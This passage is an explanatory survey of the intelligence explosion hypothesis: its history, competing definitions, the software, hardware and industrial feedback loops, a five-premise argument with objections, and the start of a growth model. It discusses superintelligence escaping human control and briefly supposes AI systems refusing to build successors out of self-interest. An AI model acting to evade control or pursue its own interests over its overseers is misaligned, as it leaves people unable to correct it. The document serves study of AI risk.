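# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and why its likelihood is hard to assess

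## What is meant by an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a large, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The hypothesis that one could happen starts from the fact that AI R&D, the research and engineering by which people design, train, test and improve AI systems, is itself intellectual work. An AI system that is good at AI R&D can help build a better one, which can help build one better still. Each round of this loop may be faster or slower than the last, and much of the dispute is about which would happen. If the loop keeps speeding up for long enough, it could quickly produce a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

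### History of the idea

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity below which machines build simpler machines than themselves and above which they can build more complex ones. In his words, the process above that level, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the passage at length. A few years later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told the audience of a BBC radio discussion programme that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers.

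I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, combined the two ideas. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought this would lead to an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that it would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling well below gifted humans, but he would have bet against it.

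The famous version came three years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to speculate about its successors because machines would design all of them.

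Good's 1962 version describes an explosion of science, while his 1965 version describes an explosion of machine intelligence. He probably assumed that the two would go together, but they need not. A good deal of the present confusion about the term comes from people talking to each other with different versions in mind.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its most popular name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented it at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. A colleague recalled von Neumann speaking earlier of an approaching singularity in history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself meant the arrival of minds greater than human ones, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four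 ways to get there: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A technological singularity in his sense therefore need not begin in an AI laboratory. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. Good's date of 1978 has passed, as has the end of the twentieth century, by which he later thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not.

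The term "recursive self-improvement" came last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and its dangers. As Zhang and colleagues explain his usage, the system must get better at improving itself, not just at its ordinary tasks. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that can develop other processes should either "flatline" or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway, when it is turned on itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

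### Telling the terms apart

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely, which is more convenient. It covers any case where AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. Humans may still do nearly all of this work, or none of it. The system may rewrite its own files or build a new system from scratch. The process may explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or gradually stop. Under this definition, Yudkowsky's "flatline or FOOM" is a claim about how recursive self-improvement behaves, which evidence could confirm or refute, rather than part of what the phrase means.

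Zhang and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguish weak from strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better within a fixed method and eventually runs into diminishing returns, while in the strong kind the method of improvement itself improves. A program that uses a fixed procedure to search for better neural network designs is weakly self-improving. If it also found better search procedures, it would be moving towards the strong kind.

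The other terms are often treated as synonyms. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an introduction for the Future of Life Institute, begins by giving "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing human intelligence. This does little harm in popular writing but a lot when estimating a likelihood, because these are different events with different chances of happening. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the terms better by treating recursive self-improvement as a mechanism, an intelligence explosion as a process that the mechanism might drive, and the singularity as the state in which the process might end.

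Takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from AI systems of roughly human ability to superintelligence. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, as reported in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a takeoff is fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The term doesn't imply a particular cause. A takeoff could in principle be quick because somebody stumbled on a single very good idea, without any feedback loop. The length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate of less than a year that starts from AI systems at human level in AI R&D alone, and such systems might still be well below human level at other things.

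Four imaginary cases help to keep all this straight.

Suppose first that AI systems take over the work of a laboratory, and research there becomes ten times as fast and stays at that speed. This is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but it is not an intelligence explosion in his terms, because he distinguishes progress that "explodes" from progress that merely runs faster by some multiple. It does meet the definition at the head of this section, since a year of advances would take about five weeks, which compresses years into months. But it lacks the runaway growth that Good described. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference with a friend who spends everything he earns until he agrees to invest. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and plans to spend the $500. The bond makes him better off every year, but his money never compounds because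 he doesn't reinvest the interest.

Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Suppose an AI system builds a successor 50% more capable than itself, which builds one 25% more capable, which builds one 12.5% more capable, with the gain halving each time. Capability never reaches two and a half times its starting value, however many generations follow. The difference between this and an explosion is one of degree, because physical limits mean that every loop must slow down eventually. A loop that multiplied capability by a million before it stalled would still be an explosion for practical purposes.

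Superintelligence might also arrive slowly and without recursive self-improvement. For example, human researchers with growing budgets and better chips might spend forty years building machines that overtake people at one task after another until no tasks are left. Hastings-Woodhouse rightly distinguishes this gradual overtaking from an intelligence explosion. It might still count as a singularity for Vinge, who cared about the arrival of superhuman minds and listed several ways it could happen, though he expected very rapid change to follow. Anyone who worries about what a superintelligence would do has reason to worry about this case too. Since an intelligence explosion is only one way of getting a superintelligence, showing that an explosion is unlikely would not be enough to show that superintelligence is unlikely.

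In the last case, AI systems can do AI R&D about as well as people, but they improve only efficiency, so that the same chips run a hundred copies where they used to run one. The number of AI workers grows rapidly, but none of them gets any cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that several recent mathematical models of the intelligence explosion are models of this case. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because the workers could always spend some of their effort on making cleverer successors. That seems right, but it leaves open how much adding workers would speed up research, since many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one very good one.

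### Three working definitions

Anyone estimating the probability of an intelligence explosion has to say what would count as one. Three definitions are in use, and they differ more than one might expect.

One definition comes from a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, AI automates most research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within less than five years. The speedup applies to technology as a whole, including drugs, materials and engines as well as software.

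*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, to refer only to the speed of AI progress. Its definition is the one at the head of this section. The paper has more than twenty authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so this usage may well become standard. The boundaries of the definition are vague, and the paper acknowledges that the term is tricky to define. At three times today's pace, two years of advances would take eight months. That literally turns years into months, but a threefold speed-up is hardly the "dramatic" acceleration the paper describes. The paper also counts as AI progress both systems that can do new things and systems that do the old things with less computing power. A pure labour explosion could therefore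 qualify as an intelligence explosion under this definition, but not under Ord's.

Philosophers have usually used a more demanding definition. Thorstad, who thinks the hypothesis is false, sets it out in three parts: the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents; it grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period; and the growth continues until it produces a fundamental discontinuity in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The number of orders of magnitude varies by author. Thorstad cites one pair of researchers who set the minimum at two or three, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

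The meaning of "accelerating rate" also depends on how growth is measured. If it is measured in percentages, as is usual, a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year is not accelerating, even though the yearly additions keep getting larger. Such steady exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. For this reason, most defenders of the hypothesis have faster than exponential growth in mind.

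To see how far apart the three definitions are, consider some possible futures.

In one scenario, AI systems fully automate AI R&D and make eight years' worth of AI progress, at today's pace, in eight months. Then the easy improvements run out, and the systems remain only somewhat better than the best human experts. Technology outside the laboratories advances about twice as fast as before, because experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, for these reasons. This scenario is an intelligence explosion by their definition, but not by the survey's, which requires technology to advance ten times as fast, or by Thorstad's, which requires systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than any human.

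Or suppose that AI systems take over most R&D across the economy, and within four years technology as a whole is advancing twelve times as fast as before. Every improvement feeds back into research on the next one. But AI research is short of computing power, so it becomes only 50% faster. This scenario meets the survey's definition but not that of Chan and colleagues, because AI advances that would have taken two years still take sixteen months. Whether it ever meets the philosophers' definition depends on what happens later.

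In a third possible future, growth is slow. Self-improving machines start at human level and take three years to double in general intelligence. Each later doubling takes 95% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, or about twenty-four years, they are a thousand times as intelligent as people and effectively run the world. Growth has accelerated throughout, even in percentage terms, and ended in a clear discontinuity, so every clause of Thorstad's formal statement holds. In his informal statement, machines become superintelligent "quickly", and readers may disagree about whether twenty-four years is quick. Even so, intelligence doubles only about 1.6 times as fast at the end as at the start. Years of AI progress are never compressed into months, and nothing in this scenario makes technological progress ten times faster within five years.

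The third example, the philosophers' definition, is the hardest to test because there is no accepted scale on which one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another. Thorstad accepts only for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion. The other two definitions have a milder problem, which is that "faster" needs a baseline. If AI systems already speed up research today, one has to decide whether to compare with today's pace or with the pace humans would have kept up alone.

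A probability that somebody gives for one of these events does not apply to the other two. The AI Impacts question that machine learning researchers answered was about technology at large, but most of the evidence that Chan and colleagues review is about AI research.

### Software, hardware and industry

AI systems can help improve AI through more than one feedback loop, and these loops differ in their generation time, the time one cycle takes.

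The software loop is the quickest. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the amount of computing hardware roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because a laboratory can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately. This is true of a faster way to run an existing model, or of better tools around it, but less true of a wholly new model, since large training runs can take three months or more. Laboratories can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

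In the hardware loop, AI systems design better chips, which are used to train and run better AI systems. AI already helps with chip design, but manufacturing the new chips and building data centres to house them takes years. In the industrial loop, AI systems and robots would build the factories, power plants and additional robots needed to produce more chips and robots, so that the whole productive base of AI could grow without depending on human labour. Chan and colleagues mention only one part of this loop, robots that automate chip production. The loop's generation time would be the time such an industry needs to produce another of the same size. Any figure for that is guesswork at present, but with today's construction times it would be years.

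A slower hardware loop could also produce an explosion, because the gain from each trip around the loop matters as well as the time it takes. A software loop that took a week and improved capability by 1% each time would multiply it by about 1.7 in a year. A hardware loop that took two years and brought a tenfold improvement would average more than threefold a year. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are disputed. The loops can also run together, and Chan and colleagues think that hardware gains would make an explosion more likely. The software loop is the only one that needs no new factories, so it could begin inside a single company with little for outsiders to see.

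For most of the time since 1965 this was a question for philosophers and novelists, but it is now a practical one because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan and colleagues report, and the leading companies say they aim to automate AI R&D.

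## The argument, step by step, with the objections

Good could fit his argument into two sentences because he left most of it out. Written out in full, the case for an intelligence explosion has five premises:

1. AI systems will match the best humans at designing AI.
2. A more capable designer can build a still more capable one.
3. The gains do not shrink fast enough from one round to the next to stop the loop.
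4. Each round is quick.
5. The ceiling on capability lies far above human ability.

If all five are true and nothing outside the loop interferes, AI systems quickly go from human ability to far beyond it.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which makes the first premise true by definition. He argued for the second premise, that such a machine could design better machines, on the ground that designing machines is an intellectual activity. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) fills in a missing step. People designed the first such machine, so if it can design better machines than any person can, it can design one better than itself.

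This is not enough to make an explosion unquestionable. If each machine improves on its designer by only half as much as the last one did, intelligence levels off. If each machine takes thirty years to build, progress is too slow to be an explosion. And if the best possible mind is only slightly better than John von Neumann's, improvement ends after a round or two. Good considered a low ceiling in 1962 and would have bet against it, but he gave no argument for that bet, or about how large the gains would be or how long they would take.

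The gap is easier to see in a parody from Chalmers's later *The Singularity: A Reply*. He defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit how good they can become. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but showing that requires facts about AI.

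### Three careful versions

Chalmers wanted to bring the argument to academic philosophers, who had mostly ignored it. He argues that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. His conclusion could therefore come true without what Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion.

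The last step depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, a system 10% more intelligent than its maker could make one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis only needs to hold until the systems reach superintelligence, which would take 49 rounds of 10% if it requires a hundredfold increase.

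Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single comparison from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of later rounds. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound. Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue, and he was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

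He also qualifies his conclusion by saying that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. For instance, AI systems might decline to build successors because they see that it is not in their interests. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government would not impose a ban, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

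The clause excluding defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but less informative. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, and he counts a lack of resources as a defeater, though he admits that the boundary is blurry. His conclusion is conditional on the absence of defeaters, so any estimate of the probability that an explosion will happen has to account for them.

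Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Thorstad reports it, replaces Chalmers's thesis with a formula in which the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort put into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula usefully separates how good the designers are from how hard their problem has become. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential, and it may be slow.

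Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that the problem becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent. He appeals to the history of computing, where capacity doubled about every eighteen months. If the effort behind each doubling was roughly constant, each further unit of capacity must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad answers that the number of transistors on a chip does not measure intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as a single missing insight that makes everything work, or a system suddenly being able to read a whole library. Thorstad finds some of these plausible as sources of improvement, but sees no reason to think the improvement would continue for long. Thorstad is right about the history. His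 objections do not refute Bostrom's fraction, but the fraction leaves open how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power an AI system gains by spending its thinking power on improving itself. He describes these returns with k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, there is a "fizzle", in which even millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish little more than a single one would. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If k is well above one and each round of self-improvement is short, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, but he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

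### Matching the best human designers

The older objections to the first premise are about whether machines can think at all. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and John Searle argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind. Yudkowsky refers readers with such worries to Chalmers and to a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Chalmers answers that the brain appears to be a machine, that evolution produced it without foresight, and that only behaviour matters here. A system that designs better AI systems will have the same effect on the world whether or not it understands anything.

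A more serious objection is that "intelligence" may not be one thing that a system can have more or less of. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't require it to be. The argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming AI systems, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about. It is not known whether that correlation holds. A system might become extraordinarily good at AI research without getting any better at ending wars, although it might then be able to build another system that was better at ending them.

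Recent events have strengthened this premise more than any other. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reported that AI systems beat human experts at some AI R&D tasks with a two-hour limit, though the humans still did better than the AI systems when given more time. By August 2026 the examples in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* included AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and that run experiments to improve them. Writing code is only part of AI R&D, and deciding which experiments are worth running may be harder to automate. Still, it is now difficult to reject the hypothesis on the ground that AI cannot do this kind of work.

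### One mind against a civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against the second premise in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, upbringing, tools and culture. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. People with exceptionally high IQs, he adds, do not take over the world. He also argues that no individual can build an AI system more intelligent than a human, because that takes a civilisation, with its books and computers, and a great deal of time. A machine slightly more intelligent than one person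 would therefore also be unable to do it alone.

Good's reasoning has a gap. He defines the machine only as better than any one of its designers, but to improve on itself, it must do better than all of them working together with their tools.

Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience does not mean an AI system needs much. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any player trained in the human tradition. People also do not combine their abilities very efficiently in groups. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people, led by four chess masters, who coordinated their moves online.

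Go suits Yudkowsky's argument because its rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. AI research has no equally easy source of feedback, since experiments take computing power and it is often hard to tell which result matters. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without a field's accumulated culture, but AI research could be a field where it cannot.

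A better answer to Chollet is that many copies of an AI system could work at once, because this is consistent with his point that advances come from civilisations. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading AI system in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the figure could be many millions. These copies would have the same books and computers as everybody else. How much they could do is uncertain. The first AI systems able to do all of AI R&D might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. But the computation needed would fall as the software improved.

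Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky convincingly replies that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including those where the past can't be used to predict the future, while AI systems will operate only in this one. Humans evolved on the savannah, but their intelligence also works on the Moon because the same laws of physics apply there.

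### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made, much as fishing gets harder in a pond that is never restocked. Economists have found this pattern in research on drugs, crops and computer chips. Thorstad adds that handing research over to machines would not avoid this problem, because the remaining questions would be hard for them too. A small decline in research productivity would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

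If returns diminish steeply enough, there is no explosion. Princeton University's centre for technology policy, CITP, published a calculation for the case where machine design is like chess, in which each improvement requires far more computation than the last. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional only to the logarithm of its current level, intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. The post concludes that this possibility alone casts real doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

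But the loop can continue even as ideas get harder to find, because the number or quality of the researchers is growing too. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes three papers and the third four and a half, ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the one before. Thorstad's pond example shows that the work increases, which Forethought accepts, but it doesn't show that the work more than doubles.

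The chip maker Intel is a common example of a feedback loop that did not lead to an explosion. Its engineers design new processors on computers that run on earlier ones, so better chips have helped make better chips for decades. The result was Moore's law, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That is fast, but the time between doublings did not keep shrinking.

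The usual answer is that Intel's feedback loop lacked its most important step, because faster chips did not make the engineers themselves think faster. Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to use their inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. In a 1996 passage that Chalmers quotes, he imagined researchers who ran on the chips they were improving. The first doubling of speed would take two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months.

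Thorstad's own figures give this answer some support. An eighteenfold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014, over about 21 doublings, is roughly 15% more effort per doubling. Researchers who became twice as fast with each doubling would easily keep up with that increase. But they would still have to wait for somebody to build the factories, and doubling the transistors on a chip need not double the speed of the researchers running on it. Intel is a good counterexample to the idea that every self-improving process explodes, but it is weak evidence about a process in which the product does the research.

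Chollet generalises from many such cases, including robots that help to make better robots and empires that use their armies to gain the means for larger ones. He thinks such systems tend to improve linearly or level off. His main example is science. His 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* had already argued that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. Yudkowsky objects that world economic output has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that no complex system can do so. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to find inside a single unified AI system. This concedes more than he suggests, because science is the closest analogy to AI research in Chollet's list, and if bureaucracy is not the explanation, exponentially growing effort may produce only linear progress.

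But whether gains count as linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and similar gains in weather forecasting and protein folding. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten times as many points in a long match, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as many. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, noting that for any scale of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. The loop depends on how much the system's output of useful AI research increases, which a chess rating does not measure on any scale.

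Yudkowsky draws his evidence that returns do not shrink too fast from human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains by roughly the same method all along. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, the later ones should have taken far longer. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the much earlier ancestor *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not require a vastly larger brain either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

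The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, the brain could have shrunk and still done the same amount of thinking, but over this period it grew. He also concludes from this that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worth having, just as cheaper electricity can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

One could object that competition among our ancestors depended increasingly on intelligence, so that selection pressure kept rising while the same amount of pressure produced less improvement. Yudkowsky admits that the pressure probably did increase. But a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a population, and one that raises it by 0.01% has almost none. If the benefit of each improvement had become very small, evolution would have stopped producing them.

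The argument is evidence against steeply diminishing returns below the human level, but its implications for higher levels are much less clear. Yudkowsky himself says there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolutionary history, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the evolutionary record ends where an intelligence explosion would begin. Evolution also rewards reproduction, and a small mental advantage may have made a disproportionate difference in the competition for mates. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may also be a one-time gain from language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, though he suspects that machines able to copy skills directly from one to another could gain much more. An AI system trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge humans have accumulated,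 so it cannot make the same gain again.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support this premise much less than they support the first. If a laboratory works twice as fast because AI writes its code, that shows AI labour is useful, but not that the next doubling will come sooner. Whether it will depends on how much additional research each further improvement takes.

### The time each round takes

A loop with good returns can still be slow, as the first nuclear reactor illustrates. In the pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, k (the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to) was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. According to Yudkowsky, growth was this slow only because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late, when fragments of split atoms break down further. With the same k but no delay, the number would have doubled every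 tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

AI research can go only as fast as its slow steps allow, and these include training runs, experiments and new hardware. Chalmers defends his "soon after" by saying that AI systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, but this speeds up only the thinking. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster without limit and the remaining tenth cannot go faster at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. He concludes that even a single bottleneck would be enough to stop an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, because tenfold progress would still be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, though not by the philosophers'.

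Yudkowsky expects an AI system to choose the quickest improvements. An improvement of 0.1% that it could repeat every hour would compound to more than six thousandfold in a year, far more than a hundredfold gain from waiting a year for a new chip factory. The compounding would continue only as long as the system kept finding quick improvements, and nobody knows how long that would be. In the MIRI reply, he guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, with ordinary computers for their experiments, might speed up AI progress fiftyfold. If this guess is right, an explosion would still follow despite a very large loss to bottlenecks.

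Forethought adds that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so the waiting time could keep falling. Ord shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, requires the generation time to approach zero, even in a mathematical model. An ordinary intelligence explosion requires a much smaller reduction. Progress in AI coding has so far done little by itself to support this premise, because writing code faster does not shorten the training run.

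### The ceiling

The laws of physics eventually limit every growth process. Thorstad's example is again the chip industry, where the smallest transistors are about ten atoms across and pushing more power through a circuit makes it overheat. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says he thinks intelligence has a limit of its own. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which after a while makes hardly any difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong about the rest.

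The fifth premise is about how high the ceiling on intelligence is. Everybody in the dispute accepts that physical limits impose one. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution, which had no foresight, had happened to stop close to the best possible mind. Yudkowsky points out that people perform badly at tasks that evolution did not prepare them for. Most of us, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. We do computer science with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people, and it would be odd if nothing could do it much better.

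Even if the human brain's algorithms were nearly perfect, machines could still far surpass us by running faster and in greater numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that could accomplish in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project accomplished in five years. He considers it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Physics does not obviously rule out such a being, although it might spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

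There is probably a good deal of room above human ability, but the strongest versions of the hypothesis need an enormous amount. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers who defend the hypothesis, set the minimum at two or three orders of magnitude. Machines have been far better than people at chess and Go for years, and each new field where this happens is evidence that the ceiling is above the human level, but not that it is a thousand times higher. Without an agreed scale, it is hard to say what would be evidence for that.

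### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating through several orders of magnitude, so the intelligence explosion hypothesis starts with a low probability and its defenders need to give "many excellent reasons" for believing it. One of his examples is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well but implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Until defenders give such reasons, he argues, others may reasonably give the hypothesis little credence, though he does not claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

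Chalmers holds that proponents must argue that there will be no obstacles or defeaters, while opponents must say which premise they reject and why. Yudkowsky points out that negating any argument for an explosion produces an argument for some other future, which also needs a defence. For example, the claim that growth will stay roughly as it is may sound modest only because nobody has examined it at the same length as the case for an explosion. It implies that replacing human researchers with machines that anyone can copy and speed up would make little difference to the pace of research, which is also a strong claim.

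Thorstad is right that defenders have the harder task in one respect, because the argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But they are not independent. If the ceiling is very high, for instance, there are probably more easy improvements left to find, and the gains are less likely to shrink quickly.

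How low the starting probability should be also depends on how an intelligence explosion is defined. A low figure is reasonable for Thorstad's version, which is sustained growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But a loop that sped up for a year and then ran out of easy improvements could satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition. Thorstad's first three objections (that the claim is extraordinary, that ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks appear) have much less force against a burst that short.

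## The mathematics of a self-improving loop

Two of the five premises concern how fast the gains shrink from one round to the next and how long each round takes. Writing the loop as an equation makes it possible to calculate how much shrinking would prevent an explosion. Most recent models begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that one substitution turns this equation into a model of AI systems that improve AI.

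### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software. It is easiest to think of A as efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much of the same work. Jones's equation gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. Most of the dispute is about the two exponents.

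The exponent λ describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. If β were 0, a fixed staff could go on improving A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. (Going from 2 to 3 takes no longer than going from 1 to 2, but the next doubling has to go all the way to 4.)

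If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Technology has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially, which Jones attributes to roughly exponential growth in the number of researchers. For A to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, the number of researchers must be multiplied by 2^(1/r) each time A doubles, where r is λ/β, the returns to research effort. That factor is about 2.4 if r is 0.8 and about 1.6 if r is 1.4.

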